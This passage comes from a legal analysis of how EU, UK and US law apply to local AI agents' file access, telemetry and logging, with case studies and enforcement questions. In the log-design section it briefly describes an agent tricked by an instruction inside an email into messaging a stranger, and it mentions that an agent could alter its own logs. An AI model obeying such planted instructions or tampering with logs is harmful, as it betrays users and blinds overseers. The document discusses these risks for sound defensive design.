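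Some audits will be compulsory. Under amendments to the AI Act that the European Union adopted in July 2026, the European Commission's AI Office may order companies it supervises to retain data it needs to assess compliance. It may also appoint independent auditors, and it can use the information only for the purposes of the Act. A retention order would give the company a legal obligation as its GDPR basis for keeping the data, but the power to order retention doesn't expressly authorise collecting new information from users' laptops.

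### What the AI Act requires

The AI Act's logging duties apply to high-risk systems. Article 12 (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The recorded events must help identify risks and major modifications, support the provider's monitoring after sale, and let the organisation using the system monitor it. For most systems, Article 12 doesn't specify which fields to record, and it doesn't say that a log must contain every prompt in full.

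Two other articles require logs to be kept. Article 19, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, applies to providers, the companies that put a system on the market. The text in the European Commission's *Article 26* applies to deployers, the organisations that use it. Each must keep the logs it controls for a period suited to the system's purpose and for at least six months, unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. Article 26 also requires employers to inform affected workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work. Someone using an agent for personal, non-professional purposes isn't a deployer.

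None of these duties applies yet. The 2026 amendments postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. A system already on the market on the relevant date generally has to comply only if its design later changes significantly, though systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. An agent that receives new models and tools every few weeks may soon lose this exemption.

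Most local agents may fall outside the duties because fixing code and sorting receipts aren't high-risk uses. But the classification depends on the purpose the provider describes, including in its advertising. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), if a provider presents a system as broadly useful and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, those uses count as part of its intended purpose. Excluding them in the terms of service isn't enough if the marketing suggests otherwise.

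On that reading, an agent advertised for "any task on your computer" could be high-risk because someone could plausibly use it to rank job applicants. A coding agent whose documents and examples all concern software would be much less likely to count as high-risk. However, an employer that adapts a coding agent to rank applicants can become the provider of a high-risk system. Wilson Sonsini's *Draft guidelines clarify which AI systems are high risk* (2026) adds that, under the draft, agents that feed information to a decision-making system count as part of one combined system.

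The guidelines aren't binding, and according to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* there is no formal timetable for adopting them. If the final version keeps this approach, it will be much less safe to assume that most local agents are exempt.

### Whether a duty to log replaces consent

The amended Act states that, apart from two provisions on special data uses, it doesn't affect the GDPR or the ePrivacy Directive. A provider therefore can't treat Article 12 of the Act as a new exemption from Article 5(3) of the Directive. The duty to log can serve as a legal basis under the GDPR, but Article 5(3), as Craddock complained, has no exemption for legal duties.

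The provider's best argument relies on the "strictly necessary" exemption. If the law forbids selling a high-risk system that can't keep logs, logging is necessary "in order for the provider" to supply the service that the user requested. This seems persuasive for the minimum logging that Article 12 requires, but it doesn't cover a fuller log that the provider would merely find useful, or sending a log off the device when it could stay there. Articles 19 and 26 apply only to logs under a company's control, and neither requires the provider to collect every user's log on its own servers.

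Makers can cite the logging duty to justify compulsory logs only if it applies to them, and it doesn't take effect until December 2027. Makers of ordinary coding agents therefore have a weaker legal justification for compulsory logs than makers of recruitment software will have.

The scope of the minimum is also open to dispute. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a 2026 paper, argues that logging inputs, outputs and tool calls isn't enough where people and AI work together in high-risk settings. It attributes many serious failures to confusion about who was responsible or to supervision that nobody really exercised. That is plausible, but recording whether a manager read a recommendation before clicking "approve" means monitoring the manager too.

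### A log designed for both laws

For each action, the bookkeeper's agent could keep an event record of what happened and a content record of the text. Here is what the two records might contain for one step after she asks the agent to remind customers who haven't paid. The retention periods are illustrative, since neither the GDPR nor Article 5(3) sets a specific length.

| | Event record | Content record |
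|---|---|---|
| Request | Request 27 | "Remind everyone who hasn't paid" |
| Action | Opened one email, 4 KB | The email's full text |
| Destination | The maker's model server | The exact passage sent |
| Permission | Allowed by a standing rule | The wording of the rule |
| Who can read it | The bookkeeper and authorised security staff | The bookkeeper; others only for a specific incident |
| Kept for | Six months | 14 days |

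Both records start on her laptop, where she can read them, and the content record is encrypted. Her employer explains the system in advance and receives only the event records, under a pseudonym that two authorised people, acting together, can trace back to her. If something goes wrong, those two people can preserve the relevant content before it expires.

The user, malware or the agent itself can change or delete a local log. The client could send a short digital fingerprint of each entry to an outside server. This would reveal later tampering without disclosing the text, but sending the fingerprint would itself need consent or an exemption.

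The agent also lists everything that leaves the laptop, including crash reports and update checks, so she could notice if a whole project were uploaded unexpectedly. Abusers could learn from this list which checks exist, as they could from one the maker publishes. The list would also need outside auditing, because a client that is faulty or built to deceive could leave something out.

Separating events from content deprives investigators of context. The event record shows that the agent opened an email and then wrote to a stranger, but not that the email contained an instruction to do so. A monitoring program that records only events would miss some attacks of this kind, or detect them only after the agent had sent the message. Pseudonyms also slow investigators down when several small incidents involve the same person.

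Short retention is the simplest way to protect people, but it probably also has the biggest drawback, because it deletes evidence. Claude Code's hidden date marker was in use for about three months before anyone published it. If content logs were kept for only 14 days, most of the evidence of a similar problem would be gone by then. Six months of event records would help show when the problem began, if they recorded the right event. For a high-risk system, the six-month minimum would apply to whatever Article 12 requires, so a provider couldn't put necessary evidence in the content log just to delete it sooner.

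Finally, the maker asks separately whether it may use sessions for research. The option is off by default, the agent works without it, and the user can inspect a session before sending it. On a work laptop, the employer would also have to agree, because some of the files belong to it or its customers. Neither the user nor the employer can consent for the customers, so the maker would also have to remove the customers' data or have a separate legal basis for using it.

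Researchers would get fewer and less representative sessions this way, with few from abusers or careful companies, so rare failures could go unstudied for longer. An agent's maker can fill some of that gap by testing the agent on invented mailboxes and projects, where full logging exposes nobody's private data.

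## How UK and US law treat the same conduct

The UK kept the EU's consent rule for devices after Brexit and has since relaxed it. The United States never adopted such a rule, so lawyers there who challenge what an agent does on a laptop have to rely on laws against deceptive business practices, hacking and wiretapping.

### Regulation 6 after the 2025 reform

Regulation 6 of the Privacy and Electronic Communications Regulations 2003 (PECR) is the British version of Article 5(3). Parliament rewrote it in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The new text prohibits anyone from putting information on a subscriber's or user's device, or reading what is already there, unless an exception listed in a schedule applies. Consent is one of those exceptions.

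The Act became law on 19 June 2025. RPC's *The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 commencement update* gives 5 February 2026 as the date when most of its remaining data protection provisions, including the new regulation 6, took effect. Claude Code's date marker and the Grok Build uploads both came after that date, so the new regulation 6 applies to any British users they affected. Claude Desktop started writing its browser manifests under the old version and continued under the new one.

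Storing and gaining access now include "instigating" either act. This partly fills a gap in the directive, which doesn't specify who does the storing. If a maker's fixed code causes a laptop to write a file, the maker can hardly argue that the laptop did the writing. It is less clear who instigates an act that the model itself chooses. When a user asks an agent to fix failing tests and the model opens a file, the user and the maker could both have instigated the access.

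The ICO says in *What are the PECR rules?* that the rules cover any software, not just websites and browsers. A company that provides an online service must also understand what other companies' code in its product does on a device. The ICO also says that PECR has no specific rules for organisations based abroad, which matters because many agent makers are American. The UK GDPR, the UK's retained version of the GDPR, can still apply to them if they offer their service to people in the UK and process personal data.

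The maximum fine for breaching regulation 6 used to be £500,000. *Schedule 13 Privacy and electronic communications* raises it to the higher maximum in UK data protection law, which the law firm Stevens & Bolton gives as £17.5 million or 4% of global annual turnover, whichever is greater. For a company with a turnover of £10 billion, the maximum is now £400 million.

### Which agent functions the UK exceptions cover

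Parliament kept the exceptions for transmitting a communication and for strictly necessary storage or access. It added exceptions for statistics, for a service's appearance and functionality, and for locating someone who needs emergency help, though the last has little relevance to agents.

The UK's "strictly necessary" exception is easier to use than the EU's. Both require the user to have requested the service, but the UK text omits the directive's word "explicitly". It also gives examples, including protecting the security of the device, preventing or detecting fraud or technical faults, and logging the user in. In each case, the storage or access must still be strictly necessary for that purpose and connected with the service the user requested.

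Crash reports, which need consent under the Working Party's test, benefit most from the UK exception, because a maker can cite the words "technical faults". Those words probably cover a report containing the error and the version number, but probably not one that includes the user's open files.

The ICO might be stricter. In *What are the exceptions?*, it assesses necessity from the user's point of view and asks whether the service would be technically impossible without the storage or access. Several respondents to its consultation questioned this approach, and the ICO replied in *Key themes* that the rules protect people's private sphere. It kept the approach in the guidance it finalised on 29 April 2026. Guidance can't remove an example that Parliament put in the law, but the ICO could use guidance to limit what a crash report contains.

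The fraud example would help a maker that checks for stolen accounts. It covers unauthorised resale less clearly, since resale isn't always fraud. The ICO also rules out detecting fraudulent clicks on advertisements, as the CNIL did in the Bing case.

None of the exceptions mentions software updates. A security fix fits the example about protecting the device, but an update that only adds features doesn't. The ICO also accepts storage or access that a company needs to comply with another law, if it has no other reasonable and proportionate way to comply. This partly answers Craddock's complaint that Article 5(3) ignores legal duties.

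The statistics exception matters more for ordinary telemetry. A company that provides an information society service may collect statistics on how people use the service, solely to improve it. The company must explain this clearly, offer a simple and free way to object, and share the data only with anyone helping to make the improvements. The schedule defines "website" to include a mobile app and "any other platform" that provides the service, so an agent's desktop client should qualify. EU law leaves it unclear whether its own exemption covers such clients.

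Claude Code's usage metrics, which are on by default, could therefore be lawful in the UK without consent. The ICO suggests switches that start in the "on" position. Anthropic would still have to tell users clearly about the metrics, and a switch that people can find only in technical documentation might not be simple enough.

The ICO limits the exception to aggregate statistics, and a company must delete the individual records once it has combined them. A maker could use an installation number to count how many people opened its agent on a given day, but not to follow one person's habits for months. Experiments that show two groups of users different versions of a feature can qualify, and the maker can use an outside analytics company that acts only as a processor.

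The appearance exception has the same notice and objection requirements. It covers adapting a service to the user's preferences, such as a dark theme, and improving how the service looks or works on the device. One of the ICO's examples is reading a device's memory to decide which features to offer. Chrome did something similar when it checked a Mac's graphics memory before downloading Gemini Nano. Google could argue that the 4 GB model also improves how Chrome works, but in Hanff's test nobody was at the computer to receive an explanation or to object.

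Like the EU's strictly necessary exemption, these exceptions don't help the maker of an entirely offline text editor. The government can add or remove exceptions by regulation, after consulting the ICO and with the approval of both Houses of Parliament.

### Computer misuse and consumer law in the UK

Under section 1 of the UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990, a person commits an offence by making a computer do something in order to gain access to a program or data, if they know the access is unauthorised. Consent counts only if it covers access "of the kind in question".

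The House of Lords interpreted those words in 1999, in a case about an American Express employee accused of looking up customer accounts outside her assigned work. It held that authority to view some accounts wasn't authority to view others of the same type. On that reasoning, a person who gives an agent access to one project hasn't authorised it to read everything on the laptop.

Prosecution is unlikely in most of these cases because it requires proof of knowledge. An agent can't be a defendant, and if a model unexpectedly opens a private folder, perhaps no person intended it. Deliberate code such as Grok Build's upload function is a stronger basis for prosecution, because somebody at xAI wrote it. A prosecutor would still have to prove that the people responsible knew users hadn't authorised the copying, and those people might honestly have thought the terms of service covered it.

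Section 3 of the Act covers unauthorised acts that damage data or impair a computer. Recklessness about the damage is enough, but the person must know that the act is unauthorised, so the offence would rarely apply when an agent deletes the wrong files by mistake.

Consumer law doesn't need proof of a guilty mind in the same way. In *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) tells businesses that they are as responsible for an AI agent as for an employee, even if another company designed the agent. The guidance isn't legally binding, according to RPC, but breaking consumer protection law can cost a business up to 10% of its worldwide turnover.

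The examples in the CMA's guidance all involve businesses that use agents to deal with customers, for instance to process refunds or run a marketing campaign. None concerns files on a customer's computer. The law behind the guidance could still apply to an agent's maker, which must not mislead the consumers who buy its product or leave out information they need to make a decision. That information seems to include whether the agent uploads entire projects.

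### Deception and unfairness in the United States

No general US law requires a company to ask before it stores or reads information on a customer's computer. In March 2001, more than a year before the EU adopted Article 5(3), a federal judge in New York dismissed a class action over the advertising company DoubleClick's cookies. The plaintiffs had relied on the federal hacking and wiretap laws. Congress never passed a cookie rule. California's main privacy law gives people notice and a right to opt out of the sale or sharing of their data, but has no equivalent of Article 5(3).

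The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against "unfair or deceptive" business practices under section 5 of the FTC Act. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions, and omitting information can be enough. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition.

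The best precedent for installed software is the FTC's 2009 case against Sears. The retailer offered customers $10 to install "research" software that it said would track their online browsing. According to the FTC, the software also recorded shopping baskets, bank statements, prescription records and details of web-based emails. Sears had disclosed this accurately, but only about 75 lines into a licence agreement, which the FTC considered deceptive. The settlement required Sears to explain any future tracking on a separate screen, shown before the licence agreement, and to obtain express consent.

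This looks much like a European consent requirement but has a different basis. The FTC objected that the software did things customers did not expect, and a maker that clearly describes its telemetry before installation avoids that objection. The case settled, so no court tested the FTC's theory, and the order binds only Sears.

In 2024 the FTC went further against Avast, the antivirus software maker. It alleged that Avast had collected people's browsing histories through its software and browser extensions, kept them indefinitely and sold them through a subsidiary, while promising to protect users from tracking. The FTC alleged that this was unfair as well as deceptive, because Avast had acted without adequate notice or consent and browsing histories can reveal people's health or religion. Avast agreed to pay $16.5 million and to stop selling browsing data for advertising.

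Grok Build's uploads fit the Sears case well. A user would expect the agent to send the files it opened, but would hardly expect it to send the whole project with its history. The uploads also continued after cereblab turned off a setting called "Improve the model". xAI could reply that it offered the setting only as a way to stop training, and the FTC would then have to show what a reasonable user thought the setting did. Claude Desktop's manifest is a much weaker case for unfairness, because a small file that nothing uses probably causes no substantial injury.

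CBS News reported in October 2026 that the FTC had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations, and Axios reported later that month that the agency had demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. The investigation reportedly covers safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. It might extend to conduct on devices, because a privacy policy that misdescribed telemetry could be deceptive, but nothing reported so far connects it to the date marker or the manifests.

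Consumers can't sue under the FTC Act, and the FTC usually can't fine a company for a first violation of section 5. A settlement like Avast's can still be expensive, and a company that breaks an FTC order faces civil penalties.

### Hacking law and Amazon v. Perplexity

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the US federal hacking law, applies to anyone who obtains information by intentionally accessing a computer "without authorization" or by exceeding authorised access. Prosecutors can bring charges and victims can sue, but most civil claims require at least $5,000 of loss within a year.

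In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), a police officer in Georgia took money to look up a licence plate in a police database that he was allowed to use only for police work. The Supreme Court held that he hadn't exceeded his authorised access, because the law covers people who enter parts of a computer that are off-limits to them, not people who misuse information they are allowed to obtain. The majority described this as a question of whether the "gates" are up or down. It left open whether a contract or policy can make part of a computer off-limits, or whether only a technical barrier can.

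If a person installs an agent and lets it read a folder, *Van Buren* makes it difficult to bring a hacking claim against the maker for using the files for a purpose the user never expected. The claim would be stronger if the user had blocked a folder in the agent's permission settings and the maker's code read it anyway. The loss requirement is another obstacle, because the Supreme Court associated loss with technological harm such as corrupted files, and copying a project leaves the original intact.

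*Amazon v. Perplexity* raises a related question about websites. Perplexity's Comet browser contains an agent called the Assistant. When a user asks the Assistant to find a product on Amazon, it takes screenshots of the page, sends them to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions on where to go next, according to the court opinion quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (2026).

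Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity that its AI products weren't authorised to use Amazon's store. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) explains that Perplexity declined to have the Assistant identify itself in a way that would have let Amazon block it. Amazon sued in November 2025, and in March 2026 a district court in California granted a preliminary injunction against Perplexity. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), the court reasoned that the users' authorisation made no difference because Amazon hadn't authorised the access.

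The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, vacated the injunction on 4 August. The court described the Assistant as "a tool, not a person" (McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). On the facts before the court, the users were accessing Amazon through their own computers, so Perplexity itself probably wasn't accessing it. The judges also worried that Amazon's theory could expose ordinary users to criminal liability.

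The court limited its new ruling to "access" under the CFAA and a similar California law, and left open whether Perplexity could be liable on other grounds. It added in a footnote that Amazon can still regulate its users' access through its terms of service. The court didn't hold that a user's permission overrides a website's refusal. In a 2016 case, *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, it had ruled against a company that kept entering Facebook with users' permission after Facebook told it to stop. That decision still stands, because the judges found the facts different.

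Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law and published McCarthy's article on his blog, points out that this could shift the legal risk to users. He also expects courts to examine how much an agent's provider does behind the scenes, because at some undefined point the provider could count as the one acting.

On 18 August, Amazon asked the full court to rehear the case, FindLaw reports. The Ninth Circuit left the ruling in place on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Amazon has since filed an amended complaint in the district court. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports Amazon's allegation that Perplexity told the appeals court something its own servers contradicted. If Amazon can prove this, the August ruling may lose much of its force, because the judges relied on the record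 they had.

The EDPB might treat the same screenshots differently. Under its guidelines, Perplexity would be accessing the user's laptop by instructing it to send the screenshots, even if only the user was accessing Amazon. The two positions don't conflict, because they concern different computers. But if an American court extended the "tool" reasoning to the laptop, the user would be reading her own files on her own computer, which isn't hacking. The CFAA would then give her little protection against actions the model chose. It might still apply to fixed code that does something the user never asked for.

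### Wiretap law

The federal Wiretap Act prohibits intercepting the contents of a communication, but generally allows it if one party consents. An agent's maker is a party to the prompts that users send it. California's Invasion of Privacy Act, from 1967, is stricter because it generally requires everyone's consent. It also lets people claim $5,000 per violation without proving a loss, which has made it popular with lawyers who bring class actions over website analytics.

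Those cases often depend on whether an outside analytics company is merely the website's tool or a separate listener. In 2021 a federal judge in California compared one such company to a tape recorder that the website was using. Other judges have since asked whether the company could use the data for itself. In *Ambriz v. Google* (2025), customers of companies including Verizon and Hulu complained that Google's AI had listened to their customer service calls. The judge let the case proceed because the customers had plausibly alleged that Google was capable of using the calls to train its models, whether or not it did so.

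The maker of an agent that sends prompts to an outside company for error logging could face the same argument. European law distinguishes a processor from a controller by what the company decides to do with the data, so a test based on what it is able to do with the data is harsher. A contract and technical limits that prevent the outside company from using the data for its own purposes would help the maker under either law.

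Wiretap law is poorly suited to stored files. The Ninth Circuit held in 2002 that the federal act covers messages acquired during transmission, not from storage, and Grok Build copied projects from a disk. An agent that reads old emails is in a similar position. An agent that listens to a live video meeting does acquire the conversation during transmission, and in California the other participants may have a claim if nobody told them it was listening.

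Rulings under the California law are hard to predict. In October 2025 a federal judge called the law's language "a total mess" and ruled for a clinic that had used Meta's tracking code, because Meta hadn't read the data in transit. Two months earlier, a San Francisco jury had found Meta liable under another section of the law for recording what women entered in Flo, a period-tracking app. Meta had received that data through a software development kit inside the app, and agents can contain similar kits.

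California also restricts "pen registers", originally devices that recorded the numbers dialled from a telephone. A federal judge ruled in *Greenley v. Kochava* (2023) that software in a phone app could be a pen register, though other judges have been more sceptical. Claude Code's marker indicated whether a server's name was on a list, so a plaintiff could argue that Claude Code was recording addressing information. Anthropic could cite an exception that lets communications providers protect their services from abuse, but it would first have to show that it is one.

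### Three acts compared

The table gives probable results if each act affected users in all three places. No court or data protection authority has ruled on any of these acts.

| Act | EU | UK | US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undisclosed configuration file (Claude Desktop's browser manifest) | Needed consent, except perhaps for a browser in which the user had installed the extension | Same result; the appearance exception would have required notice and a way to object | No rule against storing it; a deception claim is possible but weak |
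| Hidden marker (Claude Code's date line) | Probably needed consent; the GDPR also required an explanation if the marks related to an identifiable person | Better chance of an exemption for fraud detection, but the UK GDPR still required an explanation | Deception by omission, if the check mattered to users' decisions; perhaps a pen register claim in California |
| Whole-project upload (Grok Build) | Needed consent unless the user had requested a feature that required the whole project | Same result; none of the new exceptions fits | Good case for the FTC on the model of Sears; hacking and wiretap claims are weaker |

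## Which authority can act against an agent's maker

Suppose a coding agent stores an installation number on a laptop in Lyon. It later sends the number to its maker, whose European headquarters is in Dublin, with the user's email address and a list of the commands she ran. If she complains, two authorities may end up with separate cases. Storing and reading the number falls under Article 5(3) of the ePrivacy Directive, which each country enforces for itself. The maker's later use of her data falls under the GDPR, and the Irish authority leads that case.

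### How a complaint splits in two

Under the GDPR's one-stop shop, the lead authority is in the country where the company has its main or only EU establishment. A user can still complain to the authority in her own country, which passes the case to the lead authority. The lead authority investigates and sends a draft decision to the other authorities concerned, which have four weeks to object. If they can't agree, the EDPB decides. Another authority can act alone only in limited situations, for instance when a case substantially affects people only in its own country. In an emergency, it can also order measures on its own territory for up to three months.

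The ePrivacy Directive contains no equivalent. It requires each member state to give a national authority the power to investigate breaches and order companies to stop them, but it allows rather than requires those authorities to cooperate across borders.

The leading judgment on this division is the CJEU's *Facebook Ireland and Others* (C-645/19, 2021). Belgium's privacy authority had sued Facebook in 2015 over cookies, "Like" buttons and pixels that recorded the browsing of people with and without Facebook accounts. Facebook argued that since May 2018 only the Irish authority could take it to court. The judges largely agreed about the GDPR. Another authority may sue only where the GDPR allows it to decide the matter itself, and it must follow the cooperation procedures.

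But the judgment also cites a 2019 EDPB opinion that storing and reading data through cookies falls under the ePrivacy Directive, outside the one-stop shop. Under that opinion, the GDPR and its one-stop shop cover what a company does with the data before and after that step. The court repeated the opinion without adding reasons and didn't include the point in its formal answer, so a company could try to reopen the question. French judges have since treated it as settled.

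### Hanff's complaint in Malta

On 27 April 2026 Hanff complained to Malta's Information and Data Protection Commissioner about the manifest files that Claude Desktop had written to his Mac. The account of what followed comes from Hanff, who quotes the authority's emails on That Privacy Guy. Neither the Maltese nor the Irish authority appears to have commented publicly on the case.

The Maltese authority acknowledged the complaint on 29 April. On 5 May an officer wrote that the office had transferred it "in its entirety" to the DPC in Ireland, because Anthropic's privacy policy names Anthropic Ireland Limited as the controller for people in the European Economic Area. ConductAtlas' *EEA data controller is Anthropic Ireland Limited* records the same clause. The officer added that Malta's powers under the ePrivacy Directive were in any case "limited to entities established in Malta".

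Hanff replied 18 minutes later that the directive contains no such limit, and threatened to complain to the European Commission. On 8 May the authority gave fuller reasons. It agreed that the one-stop shop doesn't cover the ePrivacy Directive, which Hanff had never disputed. Since the directive doesn't specify which country's authority is competent, it relied on an internal EDPB document from 2021. That document allows an authority to act in three situations:

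- the company is established in its territory;
- the company has an establishment there, and the processing takes place in the context of that establishment's activities;
- neither is true, but national law provides another ground for enforcement.

The authority said none of these applied to Anthropic in Malta, and it advised Hanff to take the Article 5(3) part of his complaint to Ireland himself. This backtracked from its first email, because the one-stop shop could have sent only the GDPR part to Ireland. That part is also the weaker one, since the manifests don't identify anyone.

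The EDPB (2022) published the internal document a year after adopting it. The document says only that national law "may" provide a further ground for enforcement, though Hanff reads it as requiring every country to provide one. He has better support in its statement that each competent authority can enforce its own law for users in its territory. The EDPB was worried that companies would otherwise answer only to the country with the lowest fines.

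Hanff has a stronger argument in the text of the Maltese regulations. As the authority quotes them, they apply to the processing of personal data in connection with public communications services on networks "in Malta". This wording specifies where the network is, not where the company is, so a Maltese court could hold that the regulations cover a Mac connected to the internet in Malta. Hanff instead treats the authority's interpretation as proof that Maltese law breaches EU law. He also objects that the regulations mention only "personal data", although Planet49 extended Article 5(3) to any information. But the directive's own article on scope uses the same words, and the CJEU still reached its conclusion in Planet49.

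Ireland may not be able to help him either. The EDPB document says that an authority's measures shouldn't concern users in a territory outside its competence, so an Irish order might protect only users in Ireland. Hanff says the DPC told him years ago that it wouldn't investigate an ePrivacy complaint from someone outside the country. But the Irish regulations are broader than the Maltese ones. They cover networks "in the State and where relevant the European Union", according to Better Regulation's *Regulation 3 Services to which these Regulations apply* (2011). The DPC could rely on the reference to the European Union to protect a user in Malta.

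It isn't publicly known whether the DPC has accepted the transferred complaint. An index of Hanff's blog, whose top entry is That Privacy Guy's *GTA 6, player profiling and the law*, lists no later post about the Maltese case or a reply from the Commission. The DPC does supervise AI companies under the GDPR, and its *Annual Report 2025* (2026) describes its work with other European authorities on how large technology companies based in Ireland train generative AI.

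Complaints sent to Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) can take a long time. The campaign group Ekō reports that a Norwegian who complained about Meta in 2024 heard from the DPC in April 2026, when it asked them to consider settling the matter without a decision. The complainant refused.

### The right to an effective remedy

Hanff's main legal argument is that EU law obliges Malta to investigate. He relies on Article 15(2) of the ePrivacy Directive, which applies the old data protection directive's rules on judicial remedies, liability and sanctions to breaches of national ePrivacy law. The GDPR replaced that directive in 2018, and under Article 94 of the GDPR, references to the old directive count as references to the GDPR. France's Conseil d'État (2022) read the two provisions together this way when it reviewed a fine on Amazon.

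However, Article 15(2) mainly covers courts and penalties, and it doesn't require an authority to investigate every complaint. Article 15a would have served Hanff better, because it requires member states to give their authorities the powers and resources to monitor compliance. It doesn't specify whether that includes compliance by foreign companies, but a power to monitor only Maltese companies would do little for people in Malta, who get most of their software from abroad.

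Hanff also cites Article 47 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, which guarantees an effective remedy before a tribunal. Under the case law, national procedures must not make it practically impossible or excessively difficult to use a right under EU law. Malta could answer that Hanff can sue Anthropic in a Maltese court. He accepts that this option exists "on paper" but calls it meaningless for an individual complaining about a 411-byte file.

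That describes the economics fairly, but it may not prove a breach of Article 47. In the Facebook case, the CJEU rejected a similar argument about the limits on non-lead authorities, partly because people can take an authority to court if it fails to handle their complaint. Those limits still left one authority responsible for the case, so Hanff is worse off than the Belgian users if neither Malta nor Ireland will take the Article 5(3) part. A Maltese court could ask the CJEU whether this is lawful, but Hanff's account doesn't mention an appeal against the authority's refusal.

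### Why France can fine foreign companies

The CNIL has fined companies based in Ireland, Luxembourg and the United States over cookies without waiting for the authorities there. Google argued that under the GDPR's one-stop shop, only the Irish authority could act on cross-border processing. The Conseil d'État (2022) rejected this argument. It held that the GDPR defines consent to reading or writing on a device, but that the one-stop shop doesn't apply to enforcing the consent requirement. The court considered this clear enough that it declined to refer the question to the CJEU.

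Amazon's challenge, decided that June, tested the connection with France more closely. Amazon Europe Core, which ran amazon.fr, was based in Luxembourg. French data protection law applies to processing carried out "in the context of the activities" of an establishment in France. That phrase comes from EU law, and the CJEU had interpreted it broadly in 2018, in a case about a German subsidiary of Facebook that only sold advertising space.

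Amazon had a similar subsidiary, Amazon Online France, which promoted and sold advertising tools. Those tools relied partly on data from the cookies that Amazon Europe Core placed on French users' devices. The Conseil d'État held that this link was sufficient, even though the French subsidiary hadn't placed the cookies.

An agent maker funded by subscriptions may have no advertising subsidiary, but a sales office in Paris could create the same kind of link. If the office sells subscriptions to the program that writes the files, its work is arguably more closely connected to storing them than Amazon Online France's was. The maker would have a better defence if the office sold only cloud services to large companies and the complaint concerned a free desktop app.

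Amazon also objected to being pursued twice. The CNIL had received a GDPR complaint about the company in May 2018 and forwarded it to the Luxembourg authority, whose investigation came to include cookies. The Conseil d'État held that the EU rule against double punishment applies only once the first case has ended in a final decision, and the Luxembourg case hadn't. A maker can therefore face parallel investigations of the same code, although a final penalty in one country might protect it in another.

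### Court claims and representative actions

Users can sue without going through an authority. The GDPR lets them sue in the country where they live or in one where the company has an establishment, and Article 15(2) of the ePrivacy Directive arguably extends this to breaches of its Article 5(3). If it does, a user living in Malta could sue Anthropic in Maltese courts.

Compensation is harder to get. In a 2023 case against the Austrian postal service, the CJEU held that a breach of the GDPR doesn't by itself entitle anyone to damages. The person must show actual harm, although it can be slight and need not be financial. A developer whose agent uploaded a client's passwords could probably show harm, but someone with an unused text file in a browser folder would struggle to. Even if a claim succeeded, the damages might not cover the cost of an expert witness.

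Consumer organisations are better placed, and one of them brought the Planet49 case. Under an EU directive that has applied since June 2023, approved organisations can ask a court to stop a practice that breaches the GDPR or the ePrivacy Directive, without proving that any consumer lost money. They can also seek compensation for a group, but consumers who live outside the country where the court sits must opt in. The directive protects only consumers, a serious gap for coding agents because many people use them at work. An organisation also has to fund the case and decide that an agent matters more than its other targets.

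Police may also be able to act under criminal law. Hanff reports on That Privacy Guy that Maltese police have opened a computer misuse investigation into advertising and analytics software on his device. The accused is his health insurer, and the investigation has only begun, so it is little evidence so far of whether police would act against an AI company.

### Commission proceedings and the Phorm case

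Hanff has said he will ask the European Commission to act against Malta, as it can when a member state fails to apply EU law. He cites as a precedent a case he took part in. The British telecoms company BT secretly tested Phorm, a system that analysed customers' web traffic to target advertising, on tens of thousands of people. The UK authorities took no action against BT, and campaigners including Hanff complained to the Commission.

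The Commission opened proceedings against the UK in April 2009. By Hanff's account, it objected that the UK had no independent authority to supervise interception of communications, punished only intentional interception, and accepted too weak a form of consent. The first objection most resembles his complaint about Malta, where an authority exists but says it can't act. The Commission sent a formal opinion in October 2009 and decided in September 2010 to take the UK to the CJEU. The UK then changed its law, and the Commission closed the case in January 2012.

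The Phorm case shows that this kind of pressure can work, but it took almost three years and isn't a judicial precedent, because the CJEU never ruled on the dispute. The Commission can choose not to pursue a complaint, and any case it brings is against the state. A successful case could give Malta's authority power over the next foreign company, but it wouldn't produce a finding against Anthropic or compensation for Hanff.

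### A maker established only in Ireland

If a maker's only EU establishment is in Ireland, the DPC will usually lead under the GDPR, and other authorities can object to its draft decisions. A clause in a privacy policy isn't always enough to make the DPC the lead authority. In 2019 the CNIL fined Google under the GDPR over Android without going through Ireland, because Google's Irish company didn't then have real power over the relevant decisions, and the Conseil d'État upheld the fine. But Google had establishments in several EU countries. The same argument would be harder to use against a maker with only one, because the GDPR also gives the lead to the authority of a company's "single establishment".

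The Article 5(3) part depends much more on where the user lives. The DPC can act for users in Ireland, but it enforces the Irish regulations through orders and prosecutions and can't impose fines like the CNIL's. In France, the CNIL would lack the local establishment it relied on against Amazon. Malta's authority has already said it can't act. But Germany's law also covers companies that provide services in Germany without an office there, the kind of additional ground the EDPB document permits.

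A maker whose program writes the same file in four countries could therefore face a realistic risk of a fine in only one or two of them. Opening a sales office in Paris would increase that risk even if the program stayed the same. This is hard to defend as policy, since Article 5(3) protects the user's device, and a nearby sales team does not make a device in Lyon any safer.

Being based in Ireland protects a maker much less in court. If a German consumer organisation seeks an injunction over an agent's hidden files, the maker can't have the case moved to the DPC. The organisation doesn't have to show that anyone lost money, and the German court can ask the CJEU to interpret Article 5(3), as a German court did in Planet49. The first binding ruling on local agents may well come from such a case.

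## How the proposed EU reform would change the exemptions

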